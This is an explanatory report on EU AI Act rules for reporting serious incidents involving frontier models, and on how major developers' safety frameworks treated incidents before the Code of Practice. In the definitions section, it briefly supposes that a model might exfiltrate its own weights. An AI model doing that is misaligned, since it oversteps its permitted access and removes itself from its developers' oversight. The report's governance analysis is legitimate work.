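# How frontier AI developers tracked and reported serious incidents before the EU Code of Practice

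## What the EU Code requires when a model is involved in serious harm

Serious incident reporting means that companies tell a public authority when one of their products has played a part in grave harm. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required this of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out how a company can fulfil this duty. Only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with incidents, and "the Code" here means that chapter.

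It is harder to establish how the same companies handled incidents before the Code, meaning before 2 August 2025, because most of them never published their internal procedures. The evidence comes from their safety frameworks (published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models), statements to governments, security and misuse reports, outside assessments, and their handling of particular incidents. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, judged in the month the Code came out that the Code's risk management standard "goes far beyond current industry practices", but the evidence it cited concerned risk thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities. Incident handling needs its own comparison, which has to start with the legal texts. These set out what companies must do from August 2025 onwards and are not evidence of what any company actually did.

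### Who owes the duty

The AI Act places the duty on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, free or for payment. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

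That is hard to measure directly, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes systemic risk once a company has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train a model. CSET listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this class. A company can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's published answers on the Act. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

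The experts who chaired the drafting wrote, in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. They warned that the compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years if the Commission did not change it.

The duty applies to open-source models with systemic risk, since the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover them. It can also apply to models used only in-house, because the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market at least where that use is essential to a service for third parties in the EU or affects the rights of people there. The duty also covers incidents before release. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes serious incidents that arise from a model's development as well as its use, and signatories (companies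 that have signed the Code) commit to tracking incidents throughout the model's life.

### From the AI Act to the Code

The binding text is Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to keep track of, document and report "without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Commitment 9 of the Code specifies what a report should contain, how many days providers have to submit it and how long they should keep records, none of which Article 55 specifies.

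Paragraph 2 of the same article links the two. Companies may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical norm with legal effect. A company that follows neither has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Companies can therefore choose whether to sign the Code, but they must track and report serious incidents either way. CSET said signing brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act. Article 55 attaches that phrase only to harmonised standards, so signing probably gives somewhat less legal assurance than CSET suggested. Signatories do get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*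 (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission said that, for the year in between, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, require risk mitigation, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. But it prefers to begin with technical talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

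Models released before August 2025 have a later compliance deadline, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives as 2 August 2027. The Commission counts every version that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a release marketed as new can still fall under the later deadline.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act treats an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious when it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

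- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition a good deal, to include cases where a model's output is only one step in a chain of events that leads to an injury. The Code also specifies that harm to health can be mental as well as physical, which matters for chatbots that people consult about their private lives.

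The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) refers to an AI *system*, a finished product with an interface, whereas Article 55 regulates the *model* inside it. In its published answers, the Commission applies the definition's four harms to incidents and malfunctions of general-purpose models. It also reads the reporting duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches that affect the model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), whether by a thief or by the model itself. Article 3(49) doesn't mention these breaches. The Commission bases their inclusion on the separate duties in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model, and the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them. Such guidance carries less weight than the Act itself, and companies and outsiders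 were still disputing in 2026 which events qualify.

The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to report a near miss by itself to the AI Office. They include near misses in a report as supporting data when their monitoring has found a pattern that they can reasonably connect to a serious incident. To supply this data, a company must already have been logging events that hurt nobody.

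### The six steps of handling an incident

Signatories accept that tracking must be a standing practice, in place before anything goes wrong, because evidence collection that starts after an incident often starts too late. The Code explains in a recital (an explanatory clause at the front) that the relevant information is often dispersed, and may be lost, overwritten or fragmented by the time a company becomes aware of what happened. Suppose an attacker uses a model in January and the victim traces the attack in March. By then the developer may have replaced that version of the model, changed the filter that failed and deleted the conversations on its ordinary schedule.

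They also recognise, in the same recital, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, compares this to reporting a data breach under EU privacy law, which does not automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. Companies that doubt it will hold have a reason to interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

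Incident handling under the Code can be divided into six steps: finding, recording, escalating, investigating, reporting and retaining. This report uses these labels to compare companies. They do not come from the Code, but each step is based on a specific measure in it.

Measure 9.1 covers how signatories find serious incidents. They consider the Code's suggested methods for monitoring models already on the market, including user feedback, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who discover flaws), privacy-preserving logs and checks for breaches of usage rules. They also review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. To make reporting easier, they must tell users, businesses that build on or modify the model, and other third parties about the direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities. A developer that only scanned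 its own traffic for abuse would fall short of this measure and would miss a harm that first came to light in a court case or inside a customer's product.

Measure 9.2 governs recording. To the best of their knowledge, signatories track, document and report at least nine things:

1. when the incident began and ended, or the closest estimate;
2. the harm, and the person or group who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
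4. the model involved;
5. what material exists that sets out the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs behind them, and any safeguard that failed or that someone got around;
9. patterns from monitoring that have a plausible connection to the incident, such as data on near misses.

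The level of detail depends on how severe the incident was, and a company notes in its report anything it does not yet know. The fifth and eighth items are the most technically demanding. A company can describe the inputs and outputs behind an incident only if it kept them, and an investigator would also want to know which model version and safeguards were running at the time.

Commitment 9 has no measure on escalation, meaning how a suspicion gets from the employee who first notices something to someone with the authority to act. The nearest provision is Measure 8.1, under which signatories define who is responsible for systemic risks at each level of the organisation. Whoever owns those risks also manages the response to serious incidents. The Code describes one arrangement that satisfies the measure. Executives who run activities such as research or product development own the risks, and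 an executive with no responsibility for those activities, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole arrangement. Under this arrangement, a head of product could be in charge of the response to an incident involving that product, with the risk officer as a check.

Measure 8.1 contains no severity scale, on-call rota or internal time limit. These are usually part of an incident response plan, an internal procedure that sets out who does what, and how fast, once someone suspects an incident. A company with two days to file a report would probably need such a plan. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, lists internal reporting channels that staff use, and appropriate action on what they report, among the signs of a healthy culture.

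Under the closing paragraph of Measure 9.2, signatories investigate the causes and effects of a serious incident to improve their risk assessment. The main product is the root cause analysis, which looks beyond the immediate trigger. If a user's cleverly worded request produced the dangerous output, for example, the analysis would have to explain why the safeguards let it through. Signatories then use the results in their routine work under Measure 1.2, which obliges them to take serious incidents into account when they reassess a model's risks and adjust its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, some serious incidents and near misses can also trigger a review of the company's whole safety framework.

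Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm. The table lists these deadlines alongside those in Article 73, the AI Act's separate rule for high-risk AI systems.

| Type of harm | First report under the Code | First report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | no separate category |
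| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if it is a "widespread infringement" |

The Code allows companies to exceed these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances. The days are counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so the count can start long after the incident. The company must report even without proof if there is a reasonable likelihood that the model led to the harm. The first report covers items one to seven of the list above, leaving the root cause analysis and the monitoring patterns for later. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days of resolution. If several similar incidents occur within the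 reporting period, the company may combine them as long as it meets the deadlines for the earliest.

Measure 9.3 does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's awareness. The company could become aware when a support agent opens a complaint, when an analyst connects it to a model, or when an executive hears about it a week later. A company that escalates slowly may believe it has met a deadline that a regulator thinks it missed.

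The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025). The law firm act legal remarked that, because reports are due in stages, one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The form came three months after the duty took effect, so companies had to design their first procedures from the text of the Code alone.

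Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep documentation of the relevant information they gathered under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. This requirement covers incident material, so developers do not have to store every conversation with their models for five years. Other EU law on the same information, such as data protection law, still applies.

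### One invented case from start to finish

Suppose a software supplier writes to an AI company on 1 March with evidence that attackers used the company's model to break into its network. The company concludes the same day that the breach was serious and that its model was involved. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report must reach the AI Office by 6 March. The company files that day. It gives the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available material, its response and its recommendations, and says it does not yet know why its safeguards failed.

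The breach is still unresolved four weeks later, so an update is due by 3 April, and another by 1 May. On 10 May the company and the supplier close the last point of entry, so the incident counts as resolved and no further updates are needed. The final report, now including the root cause analysis and any related patterns, is due by 9 July. If the company dates and files it that day, it has to keep it for at least five years from then.

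If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the company would have had to file by 3 March. In either case, the supplier's message must reach someone within hours or days who can recognise a reportable incident, and the logs from the time of the attack must still exist.

### Why Article 73 is a different duty

Articles 55 and 73 of the AI Act are easy to confuse because both use the term "serious incident" and three of the Code's four time limits match those of Article 73. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning products for sensitive uses such as employment decisions or law enforcement, or AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. These providers normally report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, and the time limits run from awareness of the incident itself.

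A single event can trigger both duties. If a recruitment tool built on another company's model discriminates unlawfully against applicants, the tool's maker may have to report it under Article 73, and the model's developer may have to report it under Article 55 if the model's behaviour contributed. To preserve evidence, Article 73 also forbids the system's provider, during its investigation, to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. A model developer under the Code has to document the failure, but Commitment 9 does not forbid it to patch the model first.

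The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73, issued that September, does not cover the duty in Article 55. The gap between the two timetables has since widened. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

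The amendments brought the regimes closer in one respect. The AI Office will receive serious incident reports from the providers over which it has exclusive jurisdiction, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These providers include companies that make both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, with some exceptions, under the European Commission's *Article 75*. Such a company will send both kinds of report to the AI Office, which will pass the Article 73 information on to the relevant national authority.

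## What the published safety frameworks said about incidents

Most of the largest AI developers had put their own safety rules in writing before the Commission published the Code. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one each, and four more joined later. METR, the nonprofit research group that first proposed such frameworks, counted twelve in March 2025 in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

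These frameworks are useful evidence because so many developers wrote them for the same purpose within two years. But they consist mostly of promises, so they show what a company was willing to commit to in public, not whether its staff did it. A company whose framework doesn't mention incidents may still have had a procedure for them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six companies that made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework, including Mistral AI, which signed the Code.

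METR identified nine components that recur across the frameworks: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, thorough testing, a testing schedule, accountability, and a process for updating the framework. None covers what a company does after its model has harmed someone. The closest is accountability, which means checking that the company follows its own framework.

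A list of common elements could still miss a sentence or two on incidents in a particular framework. The findings below therefore come from searching the texts for "incident" and related terms, such as "noncompliance", "remediation", "escalation" and "response", and reading each passage to see what kind of event would trigger the commitment. The search covered the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including their appendices, and the chapters on evaluation, mitigation and governance in those of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. For the other six developers, the evidence is METR's comparison, which is much less informative.

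### Four kinds of report that are easy to confuse

In the frameworks, "incident" often means something other than a serious incident under the AI Act. Four kinds of report need to be distinguished.

| Kind of report | What triggers it | Who usually receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Security incident report | An intrusion, theft or leak in the company's own systems | The company's security team |
| Noncompliance report | The company has broken its own safety framework | A safety officer or the board |
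| Threshold notification | Tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability | A government body |
| Serious incident report | A model has contributed to one of the grave harms in Article 3(49) | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A single model could lead to all four kinds of event within a year. Suppose tests in February show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer informs its government. In April, the developer ships an upgrade without the tests its framework requires, and an engineer reports this to the safety officer. In June, an intruder gets into the company's network. In September, a patient dies after a clinic relies on a drug dose that the model calculated wrongly. Only the death involves harm that the model helped to cause, and a company could have excellent procedures for the other three events but none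 for this one.

The categories can overlap. If the intruder in June had copied the model's weights, the security incident would also have been a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report to the AI Office within five days. A breach of the framework can also be the root cause of a serious incident. But a noncompliance report can concern a missed test that harmed no one, and a model can cause a death even when its developer fully complies with its framework.

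### Anthropic

Of the six frameworks searched, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) came closest to describing an incident procedure. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, assigned models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that got stricter as models became more dangerous. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 applied once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had crossed certain thresholds, such as being able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons.

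Section 7.1 contains a promise to develop internal safety procedures for "incident scenarios" and to run exercises so that the company is ready for them. Anthropic gave three such scenarios:

- pausing training because a model has reached a capability threshold;
- responding to a security incident that involves model weights;
- responding to a severe jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) or another vulnerability in a released model, if necessary by restricting access to it.

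None of the three scenarios starts with an injured person, but two overlap with what the Code covers. The Code makes the theft of model weights reportable, so a procedure for stolen weights would have been directly useful in August 2025. A severe jailbreak that nobody has yet exploited looks like a near miss, but a team that had practised cutting off access to a model could presumably do the same after an attack. A training pause is a reaction to a test result, which would not count as an incident under the Code. The extent of the overlap is hard to judge because the policy doesn't describe the procedures, name the people who run them or set any time limit. The wording, "we will develop", also leaves open whether the procedures existed by July 2025.

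Section 4.1 sets out what Anthropic must show before it releases a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards. One criterion, rapid remediation, requires it to find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that the system doesn't meaningfully add to an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists patching, the ability to escalate to law enforcement, and "any necessary retention of logs" as possible techniques. Another criterion, monitoring, requires Anthropic to decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and then to check the system regularly, for example by reviewing past use.

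Log retention appears here only as an example of a technique Anthropic might use, to the extent it considers necessary, with no minimum period. When version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic said that all its models still needed only ASL-2 safeguards. It did not release its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, Claude Opus 4, until later that month, so section 4.1 applied to few products before the Code.

The ASL-2 baseline, in an appendix, also has two provisions that would help with finding incidents. Users get clearly marked ways to report harmful or dangerous outputs from within the product, and outsiders can earn a bounty for universal jailbreaks. The same appendix calls for rapid incident response protocols and incident reporting procedures, but these appear alongside staff security training and rules for lost devices, so they are about protecting the company's systems.

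Under section 7.2, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2. The trigger was Anthropic's own assessment of the model rather than an incident, so section 7.2 would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone if an ASL-2 model had contributed to a death in Europe. The policy also set no deadline for the notification.

### Anthropic's noncompliance reporting

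The most fully developed reporting process in the policy is for breaches of the policy itself. Staff can anonymously report suspected noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, or to a member of the board if the report concerns that officer's conduct. Anthropic said it would protect people who report from retaliation, track and investigate every potential breach, and take and document corrective action when a report proves correct. The officer must promptly notify the board of any breach that poses a material risk, while minor cases can wait for a quarterly summary. Anthropic also promised to publish information about internal reports periodically.

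Anthropic's passage on noncompliance contains much of the sequence that the Code sets out for serious incidents. It provides for finding problems, keeping some records, reporting to the top of the company, investigating, and making some form of periodic disclosure. It lacks a retention period and a duty to inform an authority. Anthropic evidently knew how to write a process of this kind but, at least in public, had written it for noncompliance rather than for serious incidents.

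Well before the Code, Anthropic said in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that it had recently introduced anonymous reporting to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Readers asked to see the underlying policy. One suggested that Anthropic could at least show it to an external auditor, who would publish an opinion on it, and another asked about anonymous reporting to governments.

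Anthropic later published the document under the title "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy". According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, staff report through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and the channel also seems to be open to research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. The document covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and AIWI stressed that it is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic said that other policies, not yet public then, dealt with illegal conduct and other wrongdoing. The channel would therefore not have covered a case in which a model seriously harmed a user without any breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

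### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated to version 2 in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the AI Act, one death is enough for a serious incident, so nearly every event that a developer might realistically have to report to the AI Office would fall far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its wider safety work also addresses many lesser harms.

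The framework's main text has two passages about incidents. The governance section says any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation of the framework under a separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI said it would track and appropriately investigate potential violations and correct those it substantiates. As at Anthropic, these are reports of noncompliance, but the passage gives less detail about who receives them and does not mention the board.

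The passage on safeguards is closer to the Code. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. A real attack could provide such evidence, so this amounts to a short commitment to investigate. But the review concerns whether the safeguards are good enough from now on, and OpenAI would not have to establish who was harmed, how the failure happened or whether it had affected other people.

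Most of the operational detail in OpenAI's framework is in the appendices. Appendix B sets out a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. OpenAI can then ask its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends which safeguards a model needs, to process a report urgently, while the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leadership. This is the clearest escalation route for a live emergency in any of the six frameworks, but it sets no deadline and covers only risks on an enormous scale, because of how the framework defines severe harm.

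OpenAI's framework uses the word "incident" only in Appendix C.3. For models with High capability, the appendix requires staff on call around the clock to monitor security logs and respond quickly to security incidents. OpenAI listed this among its security controls, next to vulnerability patching and penetration testing. It would help if someone tried to steal a model, but security logs would not include a complaint that a chatbot had encouraged a user to self-harm.

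In Appendix C, OpenAI listed several other useful tools as examples of possible safeguards, including monitoring of harmful requests with escalation to human reviewers, channels to law enforcement, a measure of how long it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak, and a database of every action an AI agent takes that nobody can edit. A company with all of these would find it much easier to supply the chain of events and the root cause analysis that the Code asks for. OpenAI warned, though, that the examples were not a definitive list of what it would apply to any given model.

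Anthropic also promised to rehearse with exercises, whereas OpenAI said in its list of changes that version 2 would "deprioritize safety drills" because it considered continuous adversarial testing of safeguards a more durable approach. Such testing may well find more weaknesses than an occasional drill, but it is less likely to reveal problems that a two-day deadline would expose, such as nobody knowing who should phone a regulator on a Sunday.

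OpenAI's framework contains no general promise to notify a government when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI said that, for major releases, it would publish its test results and its reasons for releasing the model.

### Google DeepMind

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 4 February 2025, centres on Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes countermeasures. If Google concludes that a model has reached such a level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share information with appropriate government authorities.

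Google's framework also describes a threshold notification, subject to four conditions. The model must have reached a critical level, the risk must be material, Google's safeguards must have failed to contain it, and sharing must help "the development of safe AI". Even then, Google only "aims" to share information, which may include the model's characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk. A serious incident report under the Code would instead start with the dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events, which don't exist when a test score triggers the notification.

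The framework also provides for a "response plan", which Google draws up when a model reaches an alert threshold in testing, rather than in response to an incident. The plan may involve adding safeguards or putting a release on hold.

Google's framework uses the word "incident" once, where it says Google should periodically review how well its safeguards work, using information such as "related misuse or misuse attempt incidents" and statistics about its monitoring and escalation processes. This implies that Google was counting such events, including failed attempts, which resemble the Code's near misses. It is also the clearest example in the six frameworks of past events being used in later judgements about risk, as the Code requires under Measure 1.2. The framework doesn't specify how Google records these incidents, how serious they have to be, or who investigates them.

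### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025), Microsoft says it monitors released models partly through channels where employees, customers and outsiders can report concerns about a model's performance, "including serious incidents that may pose public safety and national security risks". It then applies remedies as appropriate and changes customer documentation where needed.

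This passage covers harm from a model, not a break-in at Microsoft, and it invites reports from people outside the company, as Measure 9.1 of the Code does. In that respect, its incident language is the strongest in the six frameworks. But it commits Microsoft only to receiving reports. It doesn't define a serious incident or require Microsoft to record each one, find the cause or inform an authority. The phrase also covers less than it does in EU law, because a death caused by bad medical advice would not obviously threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft refers employees with concerns about the framework itself to its existing reporting channels, which offer anonymity and protection from retaliation.

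Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in the same month. It lists "Incident Response Protocols" among its current safeguards. A single sentence explains that routes for escalating and responding to incidents make it possible to quickly remedy "reported AI safety incidents", including jailbreaks. The present tense suggests that Amazon already had these protocols. They concern AI safety, which Amazon treats separately from its security monitoring. The explanation leaves open, among other things, what counts as an AI safety incident and who decides.

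Amazon was more specific about test results. If an evaluation shows that a model exceeds a critical threshold, the evaluation team reports this to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. According to an appendix on security practices, Amazon keeps records of who enters its data centres for at least ten years, twice as long as the Code requires signatories to keep incident documentation. The company gave no retention period for records of safety incidents.

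Meta (2025) said the least about incidents. The body of its Frontier AI Framework listed "misuse filtering, response protocols" among examples of its safeguards but didn't describe the protocols. Meta said observing models in use was necessary to keep the framework up to date, but it listed better methods for monitoring open-source models after release as a subject for future research.

This reflects Meta's practice of publishing its models' weights, which lets anyone run the models on their own computers without Meta seeing the requests or answers. Meta would have had to learn about most harm from users, journalists, researchers or the police. The AI Act's reporting duty makes no exception for open-source models, so Meta needed ways to hear from outsiders even more than developers that run their models on their own servers, but its framework didn't set any out.

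### The other six developers

METR's comparison of safety frameworks included those of xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. All but Cohere's covered safeguards on released models, and all but Naver's covered security for model weights. METR found accountability measures in the frameworks of G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere, but not in Nvidia's or in xAI's, which was still a draft in February 2025. Incident handling is not one of METR's nine components, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of the six had an incident procedure.

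Two of the frameworks covered harms closer to those in the AI Act, which is not the same as setting out how to report them. Cohere's focused on risks to its enterprise customers, including malware and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Nvidia's covered unlawful discrimination at scale, along with cyberattacks and weapons. Infringements of fundamental rights are serious incidents under Article 3(49) of the Act, but the larger developers mostly left them to policies outside their frameworks.

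### The frameworks against the six steps

The table shows the most relevant provision for each of the six steps. A dash means the search found nothing relevant. Entries marked "breaches" apply only to violations of the company's own framework, and entries marked "example" are measures the company named as possibilities.

| Developer | Finding | Recording | Escalating | Investigating | Reporting to authorities | Retaining |
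|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User reports, jailbreak bounty, monitoring | Breaches | Procedures promised for three scenarios; breaches go to the officer and board | Breaches | Threshold notification to US government; law enforcement (example) | Logs (example), no period |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of use (example) | Breaches; agent actions (example) | Fast track for severe harm | Review of failing safeguards; breaches | Law enforcement (example) | – |
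| Google DeepMind | Misuse detection | Implied by use of misuse incidents in reviews | Mentioned, not described | Periodic review of safeguards | Threshold notification, qualified | – |
| Microsoft | Channels for serious incidents, abuse monitoring | – | – | Remedies "as appropriate" | – | – |
| Amazon | Threat and abuse monitoring | – | Routes for AI safety incidents | – | Threat information shared with agencies | – |
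| Meta | Misuse filtering | – | "Response protocols" | – | – | – |

The frameworks cover finding incidents best, because monitoring for misuse is itself a safeguard. The columns further right in the table have fewer entries. None of these provisions commits a company to tell a public authority by a deadline about harm a model caused, or to keep incident documentation for a set number of years. The provisions on investigation are mostly about checking whether safeguards are adequate or whether staff broke the rules, and neither check is a root cause analysis of a particular harm.

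In the previous section's invented case, a software supplier tells a developer that attackers used the developer's model to break into the supplier's network. In July 2025, the response would have depended on the developer's framework. Anthropic's listed cyberattacks as a capability under ongoing assessment and set no threshold for them, so the attack alone would not have led the company to notify the US government. If the attackers had used a severe jailbreak, the company's internal procedure would presumably have applied. OpenAI would have had evidence that a safeguard was failing, and so a reason to review it. Google would have had another misuse incident for its next periodic review, and would have considered telling a government only if the model had reached a critical level for cyberattacks and the risk remained unmitigated. Microsoft would have had a channel for receiving the supplier's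 message, and Amazon a route for escalating it. Any of these companies might have called the police or the supplier's national cybersecurity agency, though their frameworks would not have required it.

### Why frameworks built on thresholds said little about past harm

Developers wrote these frameworks to decide whether a model was safe enough to develop further or release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of these developers, describes thresholds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as informing key decisions about further development and deployment. When a company has a new or upgraded model, it tests the model, compares the result with a threshold and, if necessary, adds safeguards or holds the model back. A framework designed around releases has no obvious step for handling incidents, which happen in the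 outside world, often months after the release decision.

The developers' criteria for choosing which risks to include made the frameworks even less likely to cover harm that had already happened. OpenAI tracked only risks that were "net new", meaning that the same outcome could not be achieved at the same scale or cost with tools available in 2021. The harm also had to be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Meta used nearly the same two criteria, and OpenAI acknowledged borrowing from Meta. Ordinary fraud and bad medical advice existed long before chatbots, so they would often fail the first criterion even if a model made a particular case worse. The second criterion selects disasters for which a response would come too late, and a company focused on those has reason to spend nearly all its effort on prevention.

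The two kinds of document also treat causes differently. Meta rated a model a critical risk if an attack scenario would not occur without that particular model. Article 3(49) covers harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. If a model gave an attacker modest help with a plan that might have succeeded anyway, the help would be minor under Meta's test but could still be reportable under EU law.

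Finally, the companies didn't think the disasters they were preparing for could happen yet. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It called past deployment an important source of information about existing risks, but argued that new kinds of risk may call for safeguards against harms that have never occurred. On that view, developers had no severe incidents to learn from and would have been reckless to wait for one.

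I find this a good explanation of the silence and a weaker justification for it.

A threshold is a prediction about which models are dangerous, and incidents show whether the prediction was right. If a model that passed its tests later helps someone carry out a serious attack, the tests or the threshold probably missed something. Google's plan to use misuse incidents in its reviews reflects this. Older high-risk industries take a similar approach. Aviation authorities, for example, investigate crashes as well as certifying aircraft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) drew on aviation, nuclear power and finance for the 65 criteria it used to grade the frameworks.

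Incident handling seems to have come into safety frameworks from the EU. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample that anyone may use, has a section headed "Serious incident response readiness". METR based the sample mainly on the third draft of the Code and secondarily on its own survey of company frameworks, which includes no such element.

### Whether incident handling belonged in other documents

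Developers could fairly object that a safety framework is the wrong place to look for an incident procedure. All six described theirs as part of a larger system. Meta said its framework was one component of a wider governance programme and did not reflect every risk the company assesses. Anthropic referred readers to its Usage Policy for fraud, misinformation and incitement to violence. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in version 2, it said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and its ongoing investigations of misuse, including influence operations. On this view, the framework governs releases, while security, abuse and customer support teams handle what happens afterwards under their own procedures.

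There is some evidence for this. In a questionnaire for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Amazon answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an incident response programme for AI systems that fall short or that people misuse. This goes well beyond the sentence on reporting channels in the company's 2025 framework. But Amazon's one-word answer doesn't explain how it uses the reports, and Microsoft's account dates from after the Code, so it can't show what was in place before August 2025.

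Given this objection, an empty cell in the table doesn't prove that a company did nothing about incidents, but it still means that the company's framework didn't cover that item. A company that handles incidents in separate documents also needs a way for the people who investigate abuse to pass what they learn to the people who judge whether a model is safe to release, and only Google's framework clearly provided one. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) later added incident monitoring to its ways of identifying new risks.

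Leaving incident procedures out of the published frameworks could also weaken enforcement inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to investigate breaches of their frameworks, but not of procedures outside them. If staff ignored an unpublished incident procedure, the noncompliance process would not necessarily apply, and nobody outside the company would know the procedure existed.

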